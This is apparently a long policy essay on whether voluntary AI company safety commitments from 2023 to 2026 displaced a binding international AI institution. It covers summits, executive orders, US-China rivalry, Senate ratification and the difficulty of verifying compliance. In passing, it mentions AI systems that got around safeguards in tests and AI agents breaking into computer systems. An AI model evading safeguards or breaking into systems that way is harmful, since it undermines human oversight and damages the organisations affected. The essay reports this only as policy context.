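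A month after the red lines letter, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked for more. Its open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until the technology was reliably safe and had public support, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). None of the companies' promises goes nearly that far. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published their own open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

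These letters can't show whether demand fell, because only people who still want binding rules sign them. A campaigner who decided in August 2023 that the White House commitments were good enough would have moved on to another cause. Better evidence would be a list of the people and groups who wanted a treaty in early 2023, with a record of what each did next. The budgets of treaty campaigns would also help.

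Governments made the most important appeal, because only they can create an agency. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 leaders backed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. They represented 21 countries and the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

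The leaders asked for three sets of measures:

- Companies should test models before release and let independent evaluators in, with the testing mandatory.
- Governments should agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, quotes this wording.

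The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the leaders' call as a demand for binding safety measures. That is accurate for the part about testing, but the leaders only wanted to explore creating an institution, and their call is not binding. It was still an advance on 2023, when Guterres had to point out that he couldn't create an agency himself. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, and President Trump told the General Assembly that week that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

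In the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories listed the earlier call for an international institution and the companies' Seoul commitments in the same sentence, among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". The six governments that signed at the launch, including France, apparently saw no conflict in building on both. They agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and placed compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities.

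The September call came nine days after Amodei offered independent evaluators access, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The leaders also asked for independent evaluators, but as part of a package with mandatory testing and a possible international institution. So the offer clearly didn't satisfy all of them, though it might have persuaded other governments not to sign.

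The leaders made their call three years after the first company promises, citing AI systems that had recently got around safeguards in tests and broken into real computer systems. The promises may have persuaded governments to wait until something went wrong, which would fit the weak form of the substitution claim. But governments often ignore a risk until there is an accident, with or without promises from industry.

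Governments' demands don't always follow public opinion either. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly that failing to address the regulation of big tech and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission", according to Global Times. Yet Brazilians were the only people in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment who slightly preferred AI rules written by technology firms to rules written by government.

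Some campaigners thought the world leaders at the UN had not gone far enough. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute that calls for coordination were welcome but the situation required practical solutions.

### How to test the effect of the promises

Lundgren and Tallberg came close to testing this, but they didn't tell participants about a real company promise, so they couldn't measure how people react to one. A direct test would repeat Malhotra and colleagues' experiments with the AI companies' promises in place of environmental programmes.

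How the researchers describe the commitments would matter a lot. People who hear only about the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models will probably be more impressed than people who also hear that companies set their own thresholds, so each description would need its own group. To test whether wider participation makes a treaty seem less necessary, the researchers could also show some people the White House list of signatories, which has no Chinese company, and others the Seoul list, which has at least one.

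They should then ask separately about a law that copies the promise, a stricter law, and an international agency with inspectors, since the promises may affect support for each differently. Ideally, they would also give people a chance to act, such as by sending a message to their representative, and ask the same questions again a month later.

The sample would have to be large if the effect is small. For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is roughly

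n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share who support the rule and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The two constants are the usual choices, which give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. If 55% of people support a treaty, detecting a 10-point fall takes about 390 people in each group. Detecting a 3-point fall, about the size of the effects that Lundgren and Tallberg found for firms and for international rules, takes about 4,300 in each.

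Researchers could study 8,600 voters this way, but there aren't that many diplomats working on AI, and diplomats matter most for a treaty. To study them, researchers would have to rely mainly on interviews and official records.

Old polls could help too. Brookings describes AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies of public opinion between 2014 and 2023. A pollster could repeat one of the earlier questions word for word with a similar sample, which would finally produce a proper trend.

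Even a very good experiment run now might miss an effect that the promises had in July 2023. Participants may since have heard about AI agents breaking into companies, so a promise that would have reassured them in 2023 might no longer do so.

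## Did governments treat the promises as a first step or as a replacement?

The Biden administration treated the 2023 promises as a first step towards American law, while the Trump administration has treated its 2026 accord as an alternative to regulation. Neither presented company promises as a step towards a binding international institution. Public statements and press reports around the three announcements don't show any official dropping a plan for a treaty or an agency because of the promises, but the governments that arranged them aren't known to have had such a plan.

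### July 2023: law at home, a "framework" abroad

Three days before the White House announcement, Guterres told the UN Security Council that he welcomed calls from some countries for a new UN body to help govern AI. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) names two of his models, the IAEA and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Only the IAEA has inspectors. Guterres had also appointed a board to report on the options. So in July 2023 the binding option was an idea under study, with no draft text or date for negotiations.

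The White House did not adopt the idea. In the fact sheet that AGORA reproduces, it promised to work with allies on "a strong international framework" for AI, a phrase that could mean anything from a treaty to a list of principles. It planned to work through the G7's Hiroshima Process, Britain's upcoming summit and the Global Partnership on AI, none of which could make rules binding on companies. The 20 governments it had consulted included Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, but not China.

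Within days of the announcement, Noah Greene of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the White House was not calling for an intergovernmental organisation to regulate AI, as others had. He thought such organisations were too slow, citing the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, and suggested that American diplomats might achieve more in talks with China or Britain. The weak form of the substitution claim describes this kind of trade-off, but here bilateral talks, rather than the company promises, would have taken up the diplomats' time. Greene didn't suggest that the promises had made an agency unnecessary.

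Officials were much more definite about American law. The administration announced in the same fact sheet that it was writing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Fortune described the promises as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had said he would introduce a bill.

Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge, gave the same account three years later. "We recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough," he told Sanger (2026), adding that this was why President Biden followed up with an executive order. People tend to remember their own decisions more favourably over time, and Buchanan had reasons to present the pledge well, since he had a book coming out on efforts to control AI and had consulted for Anthropic. But the fact sheet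 supports his account, because the administration announced the order on the same day as the promises.

Buchanan was talking about what the federal government should do, though, and he doesn't mention any international institution that the pledge was supposed to lead to.

### From the promise to Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of red-teaming. Probably no model on the market had reached that threshold.

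The order therefore turned part of a promise into a duty, which was a real but fairly small second step. Under the July commitments, a company had promised to test its models, and the order also required it to show the government the results if the model was large enough. The company didn't need a licence, and it could still release a model that had done badly.

Biden's order put the State Department in charge of building an international framework for AI, partly by encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those the American companies had made. Biden also asked the department to work with other countries on common principles for regulation. On the same day, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI would test their models, report on their abilities and secure their weights.

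By the end of October 2023, the administration was adding legal duties at home and seeking more promises abroad. This is decent evidence that American officials regarded voluntary commitments as a large part of the international framework, not just a stopgap until one arrived. It isn't evidence that the promises displaced a treaty, because the administration hadn't proposed one in July either.

Michael Depp, another CNAS researcher, had anticipated the problem. He described the administration's "flurry of activity" as mostly non-binding, and argued that going further would take both action by Congress and an international agreement with more than principles in it.

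### Bletchley, November 2023

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, 28 countries, including Britain, China and the United States, committed to work together on the risks of powerful models (Tech Monitor, 2024). The European Union also signed. The signatories agreed to identify risks together and develop domestic policies, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They took on no legal duties and did not open negotiations on a treaty.

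On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments would have a role in testing new models before and after release. This arrangement was also voluntary. It gave governments some access to the models, which an agency might otherwise have provided, so they had slightly less need of a treaty to find out whether the next model was dangerous. No minister is known to have drawn that conclusion in public.

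A week earlier, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had said that Britain would not rush to regulate because governments could hardly write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. In February 2024 his government added that every country would eventually need legislation, once the risks were better understood.

That makes the promises a first step, but with no date for legislation. Nobody had defined when the understanding of the risks would count as mature, and each new generation of models brings risks that officials have yet to study. A government can therefore sincerely intend to legislate and still wait a long time. This fits Egorov and Harstad's finding that the possibility of self-regulation leads to delay. However, Sunak was waiting because he lacked knowledge of the risks, and he might have waited just as long if the companies had promised nothing.

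France, Germany and Italy came closer to asking for promises in place of law. Later in November 2023, they proposed that the EU's AI Act should leave developers of the most general models to follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, because they worried that strict rules would hurt European developers. They mostly lost the argument, and the agreement EU negotiators reached in December included binding duties for those developers. The dispute shows that governments were willing to argue openly for self-regulation over binding rules, which makes it a little more significant that none is known to have cited the White House commitments to argue against a treaty. But the dispute concerned a regional law, so it is not evidence that a treaty was lost.

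The board that Guterres had appointed finished its work in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, but not an international agency for the time being. It wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. The board also argued that AI could not be left to markets alone, so company promises seem unlikely to have satisfied its members. The UN later created the scientific panel, with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio as a co-chair.

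### How the promises outlasted the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty to report had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports but never finished it, and Congress had passed no law on testing frontier models.

The company promises outlasted Biden's executive order. Under their own terms, they were to apply until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and a company might have argued that the order did so. The signatories in Seoul evidently didn't think so, because they reaffirmed all eight practices in May 2024, while the order was in force. When Trump revoked the order, no federal rule on testing frontier models was left, so the promises, which were supposed to be temporary, had become the main part of Biden's policy.

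The administration that collected the promises did take a second step, but Trump undid it with a signature. This could happen without anyone deciding that promises were better than rules. A statute would have been much harder to undo, because Trump would have needed Congress. A ratified treaty would have been somewhat harder to undo, although American presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority.

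The order's main institution survived in a weaker form. Sanger writes that the US AI Safety Institute, a small Commerce Department unit meant to set standards and test models before release, has since changed its name and become a "bit player". Britain's equivalent is far larger and more powerful.

### May 2024: Seoul had no treaty text to postpone

Britain and South Korea announced the second set of promises on 21 May 2024. On the same day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which called for national safety institutes to cooperate and for national systems of regulation to be compatible. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

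As far as is known, no state proposed treaty text at the Seoul summit, so the promises didn't displace a draft there. They may still have discouraged a treaty earlier, by making it seem unnecessary before anyone began to write one. Evidence for this would have to come from the records that the summit's planners kept in the months before it.

Binding rules made progress elsewhere that week. The Council of Europe adopted its treaty on AI, human rights and democracy on 17 May. EU ministers gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May, the day companies made their promises in Seoul, so the EU welcomed the promises and passed a binding law within hours of each other. Negotiators had settled the main points of both the treaty and the Act before the companies signed, so neither text could have changed much by then.

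Voluntary promises could also weaken an international rule without preventing its adoption. Under the Council of Europe's treaty, member states must address the risks from private companies, but they can do so either by applying the treaty's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". A government that wanted to avoid new legislation could try to argue that its companies' voluntary commitments were such a measure, though the other members might not accept this.

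People who welcomed the Seoul promises usually presented them as part of something larger. Sunak called them a precedent for global standards on AI safety. Bengio, who had led the scientific report for the summit, called the commitment an important step towards an international governance regime, and Tech Monitor quotes him as saying that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Bengio was advising governments and could not commit them to anything, so his comments are better evidence of what experts expected than of what ministers had planned.

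Ministers did agree on one relevant task, which was to work on identifying the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. The companies had just promised to set their own thresholds by the same date. If governments had finished the task, they would have had a common standard for judging the companies' thresholds, and perhaps the technical core of a treaty.

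### What Paris and New Delhi did with the promises

Governments did not agree on common thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. It took note of the earlier voluntary commitments and also covered access to AI, jobs and energy use, among other subjects.

This is the closest the summits came to abandoning a plan for shared limits. Other changes could explain it besides governments deciding that company thresholds were good enough. France had broadened the agenda well beyond safety, and the United States had a new administration, whose vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain both refused to sign even the mild declaration that resulted. Britain said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance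 and did not deal adequately with national security. Neither government gave the company promises as a reason.

The abandoned task was also non-binding, so finishing it would not have produced a treaty. It would have made one easier to write.

In July 2024, Britain's new government promised to legislate on the most powerful models. This would have been the second step, for which Sunak's government had set no date. The new government then postponed the bill.

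India announced further voluntary commitments at its summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Companies agreed to share statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Both are useful, especially for countries whose languages AI companies have neglected, but neither has much to do with holding back a dangerous model. At the same summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

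At the summits after Seoul, governments thus treated the company promises as something to acknowledge or add to, not as a draft for binding rules. This gives some support to the weak form of the substitution claim, because a host who can announce new promises has something to show for a summit without risking a failed negotiation. By the time of the New Delhi summit, however, an American refusal would have been an obstacle to a treaty whatever the host wanted.

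### September 2026: Trump rejects global oversight, then signs the accord

The binding option was more concrete in September 2026 than in 2023, because on 21 September more than 20 leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution. Hindustan Times reports that they also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, and that Guterres welcomed the initiative. But they left the details to later negotiations, including the capability thresholds at which states would have to convene.

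Trump rejected international control of AI in his General Assembly speech the next day. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he said this was because he didn't want to stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He added that the United States would lead safely and responsibly and would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

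Trump gave the speech seven days before the companies signed the accord, so the accord can't have been the reason for his refusal unless he already knew it was coming. Neither Xinhua nor Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that he mentioned company promises. An agency for frontier AI would need American consent, so the strong form of the substitution claim looks weak for 2026. The speech is much weaker evidence about 2023, when a different president was in office and might have responded differently to an actual proposal.

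The companies were then asking for more international action than Trump wanted. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September, in a session organised by France. According to Roytburg, an OpenAI spokesperson had said that Altman would probably discuss the importance of international cooperation. This is evidence against the idea that the companies took a promise to Washington to talk Trump out of a treaty. It doesn't prove that they wanted a binding institution, because an executive can support cooperation in general and still oppose an inspectorate.

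Trump had also already decided against new domestic regulation. In June he had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The White House (2026) had also proposed a legislative framework that, according to an unreviewed summary, would promote innovation without new regulatory bodies and override state AI laws. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the administration repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation.

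At the signing, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump said the companies were "really going to be policing each other" and called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".

"Morally binding" is an odd phrase for a government to use about an industry it can regulate. A moral duty gives nobody else the right to inspect a company or the power to stop a release, though a chief executive who has signed a document next to the president may well feel bound by it. In practice, the government was telling the public that companies had a duty and that it did not intend to turn that duty into law.

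The signed text is less final, because it leaves room to write the promises into law later. But the 2026 text names no bill and no agency to write one, whereas the Biden administration announced an executive order and legislation when it presented its own set of promises. An official who wanted a law could quote the 2026 text, but it is weak evidence that the Trump administration saw the accord as a first step, especially given what Trump and Vance said about it on the day.

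### How much weight to give David Sacks

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made the statement that best fits the substitution claim. After the signing, he wrote on social media that the accord was "far better than waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen". Sanger quotes him as one of the accord's most enthusiastic supporters.

Sacks had left the White House early in 2026, so he was speaking as a private citizen. He had helped shape the administration's earlier policy and still had good access, as he sat near the centre of the table at the lunch for AI leaders. His comment may well reflect how some officials thought, but he wasn't stating government policy or describing a decision to drop a treaty.

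Sacks's comment also counts against the strong form of the claim. If an international agreement "would probably never happen", as he believed, then the accord didn't prevent one. In Maxwell and colleagues' terms, the supporters of a treaty were already close to blockaded, and companies would have needed to offer very little to keep them that way. The comment is better evidence for the middle form, because Sacks was telling his readers to prefer the accord to an international agreement. That argument could lower demand for a treaty among people who trust him, whether or not a treaty was ever likely.

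Sanger thinks Sacks was undoubtedly right about how long an agreement would take, and points out that the American and Chinese presidents had just met and agreed on little more about AI than a plan to convene experts.

### How others read the accord

Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it let companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Buchanan, comparing 2026 with the time of his own pledge, thought it was "even clearer now" that the federal government would have to act. None of the three described the accord as a step towards an international agency.

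Some readers may have thought the accord went further than it did. Sanger reports that the companies committed to embed outside experts in their development process, an idea he traces to IAEA inspectors. But the text quoted by Republic World does not require the external auditor to work inside the company or to be allowed to warn the public. If a careful reporter can think the accord provides for something like nuclear inspectors, other people probably can too, and they may then ask for less.

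The administration was also stricter with companies than the talk of self-policing suggests. According to Roytburg, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump posted that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that Trump had taken control of frontier model releases through what amounted to a licensing regime, without clear authority from Congress.

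If that is right, "replacement" only partly describes the accord. The administration rejected new rules but kept the power to intervene when it chose. A president who works this way has little use for a treaty, since it would commit him to the same standards for every company and give foreign governments a reason to complain when he departed from them. The Cato Institute, which likes the accord, worried that because the text doesn't define the government's powers, it leaves the executive wide freedom to punish companies with little justification.

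### What the administration has done with the accord since October

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, it is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October.

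One of the task force's vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Baker Botts reports that the task force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, and that Ferguson has opened an FTC investigation into several of them. He has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep competitors out. He therefore favors stricter enforcement of existing laws and is suspicious of new ones. This means some law applies alongside the companies' promises, but it moves enforcement towards American courts and away from an international body.

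On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, officials met representatives of the six companies and set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them as follows:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor. The companies also announce how they will put their internal controls in place.
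- **By 31 January 2027**, the companies have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes these as official deadlines for the four central goals of a non-binding accord. They improve on the September text, which had no dates. From January, outsiders can at least ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But the reports of the meeting mention no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, and boards only have to aim to meet it.

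The order of the dates is also a little awkward, because the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check. This may do no harm, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. But there is also no common standard for the audits. The signatories stressed the need to develop one and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

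That choice gives the Forum a new role, but two of the signatories, Nvidia and xAI, were not members as of June 2026. They will have to join or work with a body in which they have no seat. The industry will also write the audit standards for its own promises, while the government handles the timetable.

The Cato Institute's question about what a good audit is worth remains open despite the dates. A company still doesn't know whether passing an audit would protect it from a federal lawsuit, or what the government would do if the company failed.

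The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' second deadline. It would be an obvious place to recommend turning the four layers into law, but the task force will have had almost no time to see whether the layers work.

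## What else explains why no binding international institution was created?

A binding institution covering both the United States and China would probably not have existed by late 2026 even if the companies had promised nothing. The two governments distrusted each other, and no American president could count on the Senate to approve a strong treaty. These obstacles explain less about why the countries that wanted rules never began building an inspectorate among themselves, so the companies' promises could have mattered more in that case.

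### Rivalry between the United States and China

Each government worries that limits on AI would slow its own companies while the other country's companies carried on. Both might prefer moving carefully together to racing. But holding back alone is the worst outcome for each, so neither will do it without good evidence that the other is holding back too. A treaty would have to provide that evidence through inspectors, who would need to see things that both countries regard as secret.

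Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This makes limits awkward to negotiate, because the United States doesn't want to give up its lead and China doesn't want to make that lead permanent.

The United States and China have still talked about AI. Officials from both governments met in Geneva to discuss it in May 2024, and their teams discussed it again during trade consultations in September 2026, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

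The White House called this agreement the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The different names matter little in practice, since both versions commit the countries only to "exchange views". The announcement of a communication channel for AI incidents gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

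In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the next round for 27 November, but it is unclear what, if anything, came of it. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) was still proposing that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system. The confirmed results of the year's diplomacy are therefore a dialogue and an unfinished hotline, with no duties for companies. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

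The hotline may need binding domestic rules to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary exchange would not be enough, because a company could choose not to report an accident that Beijing needed to know about.

Even if the companies had promised nothing, this rivalry would have made an agency that included both countries very unlikely. It would not have stopped the United States, Britain and the EU from founding one without China, and might even have encouraged them to. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports from interviews that the Biden administration saw a treaty among democracies partly as a tool in its contest with China. But that treaty dealt with how governments use AI. An allied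 agency that could delay American models would have put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, so the rivalry was a reason to avoid strong rules even among Western allies.

### What the US Congress would accept

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Congress also controls funding for an agency, and a president would almost certainly need a new law to give foreign inspectors the right to enter American data centres. Presidents can make some international agreements without the Senate, but these don't give them any power over companies that they don't already have under domestic law.

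The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it, and it has never approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. An international institution can also lose American funding. In 2011 the United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, because American law barred funding for any UN agency that admitted Palestine as a member.

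The best evidence about AI comes from the Council of Europe's treaty. According to Hoxtell, Congress was still debating how to regulate AI at home, and the Biden administration could use only the powers it already had. Its negotiators asked for broad principles and wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector, to avoid promising other countries anything the administration might not be able to carry out.

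So without the companies' promises, an American president might have signed an AI treaty and then failed to ratify it. Other countries could still have set up an AI agency that started work without the United States. The organisation preparing to enforce the test ban runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations even though that treaty has never come into force. But the AI agency would have had no right to inspect most of the leading developers.

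The companies' promises might also have influenced Congress. A senator who believed that the companies were handling testing adequately had less reason to support a law on testing, and without such a law American diplomats had less to offer other countries. If so, the promises and the difficulty of passing a treaty would be parts of the same explanation. This argument is weaker if Congress was already hard to persuade before July 2023, as its record on other treaties suggests.

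### Disagreement about which risks are real

Governments can't easily draft a duty to prevent a danger when they disagree about what the danger is. Some officials worry most about engineered pathogens or loss of control. Others worry about discrimination, surveillance or being shut out of the technology, and may see talk of catastrophe as a distraction from harms people already suffer.

According to Hoxtell, the United States and Britain favour light rules that protect growth and national security, the EU concentrates on risk management and human rights, and India, Brazil and Canada are looking for a balance. The United States and China also hadn't agreed on basic definitions. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, put the definition of a "major risk" first among the possible topics for the November talks. It also asked which kinds of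 model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, and argued that later coordination was impossible without common definitions.

Disagreement about a risk does not always prevent a treaty. In 1985, while scientists were still arguing about how serious the damage to the ozone layer was, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which contained hardly any specific duties. Two years later, with better evidence and more political will, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible.

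If the companies had promised nothing, we would therefore expect disagreement to lead to a scientific panel and perhaps a vague framework treaty, with stricter rules left for later. Governments produced something fairly close to that. Disagreement explains well why international rules on AI are weak, but it explains less well why governments never formally negotiated over frontier models in particular. Governments that were unsure about the risks could have opened talks on a framework and argued about the details there.

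### No agreed way to check compliance

Trained AI models are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and take samples, but a model is a file that somebody can copy, and its dangerous abilities may appear only when a skilled tester looks for them. Inspectors of AI would probably start with the specialised chips, which are expensive, easier to count and concentrated in large data centres.

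Counting chips doesn't tell an inspector what they are doing. The same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a new model at night, and the logs that would distinguish the two may reveal commercial or military secrets. A limit on computing power also loosens over time as training methods improve. Suppose that developers need half as much computing each year to reach the same ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a treaty that kept the original limit would miss it. (The rate of improvement is an illustration.)

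The lack of an inspectorate didn't prevent states from banning biological weapons, but it made the ban much easier to break. The Biological Weapons Convention has been binding since 1975, yet the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while belonging to it. States later spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, which the United States rejected in 2001.

The same problem could easily explain why AI had no agency like the IAEA by 2026, whether or not companies had made promises. It doesn't explain why there was no treaty on frontier models at all. The certification plan of Trager and colleagues would have avoided part of the problem, because it had domestic inspectors check the companies.

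Governments could have funded more research on verification in 2023. If the voluntary commitments made that research seem less urgent, they helped keep verification an obstacle to a binding institution. But they may also have advanced verification, since an international inspector would need tests for dangerous abilities, and companies developed some of those tests while carrying out their commitments.

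### The slowness of diplomacy

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese diplomats took about 18 months to agree on that one sentence. The statement set up no inspections, and it is hard to think of an AI rule that either country would have accepted more easily.

The IAEA's timetable is a more useful comparison. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, states adopted its statute in October 1956, and it came into existence in July 1957. If an AI agency had moved at the same speed after Guterres endorsed the idea in June 2023, states would have adopted its statute in April 2026 and it would have opened around February 2027. It would therefore have been unreasonable to expect a working agency by late 2026, even if the companies had never made their voluntary commitments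 at the White House.

But on that timetable a text should have been finished by then, and no group of governments had opened formal talks on one. Slow diplomacy can explain unfinished talks, but it can't explain why talks never started, which is what the strong form of the substitution claim is about.

The comparison makes the AI agency's position look stronger than it was in one respect, since Eisenhower led one of the two main nuclear powers and Guterres had no country behind him. Having a powerful country as sponsor seems to matter a great deal. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its treaty a year later. The treaty required little of them, which must have helped.

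### Several obstacles at once

A global treaty had to get past all of these obstacles, so the chances of getting past each one multiply. Suppose that, without the promises, there was a 40% chance that the United States would accept a treaty, a 30% chance that China would accept if the United States did, and a 50% chance that the two could then agree on how to check compliance. The chance of a treaty would be 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%.

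Now suppose that the promises halved the American chance, to 20%. The overall chance of a treaty would then fall by half, from 6% to 3%. In 100 such cases, the promises would have prevented a treaty in only 3, and in 94 there would have been no treaty even without them.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. When other obstacles are large, the promises could have reduced demand for a treaty considerably, as the middle form of the claim holds, and still be an unlikely reason why no treaty exists.

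### Other outputs that bound nobody

Governments could point to non-binding policies of their own, as well as company promises, as evidence that they were acting on AI. International AI policy had been mostly voluntary for years. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019 and UNESCO its recommendation on ethics in 2021, both before companies made their commitments to the White House. Hoxtell cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, most of them non-binding. Governments that already preferred guidelines to binding duties did not get that preference from the companies.

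**The G7 code of conduct.** The G7 began its Hiroshima Process on AI in May 2023, two months before the White House commitments, and published its code in October. The code overlaps heavily with what the seven companies had promised. It may have satisfied some of the demand for international rules better than those promises did, because governments had agreed on it. The code also makes the effect of the companies' commitments harder to isolate, because the White House promoted them through the G7. Any demand the code satisfied may therefore count partly as evidence that the commitments substituted for a binding institution.

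National AI safety institutes may be part of the explanation, because an institute that tests models before release does some of the work an international inspector would do. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and several other countries followed. But most countries don't have one, and the institutes have usually depended on companies for access to models. They might make an international agency easier to build later, since it would need people who know how to test models.

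The institutes probably competed with an international agency more than the companies' promises did, because they took public money and expert staff that an agency would also have needed. But the early institutes would have had much less to test if the companies had not agreed to give them access, so the promises may be partly responsible here too.

**The UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI** could have eased pressure for an international agency after the General Assembly created them in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, much as the proposed Commission on Frontier AI would have done, and the dialogue gives every country a place to discuss governance. They can't explain why governments did so little in 2023 and 2024, because they came more than two years after the White House commitments.

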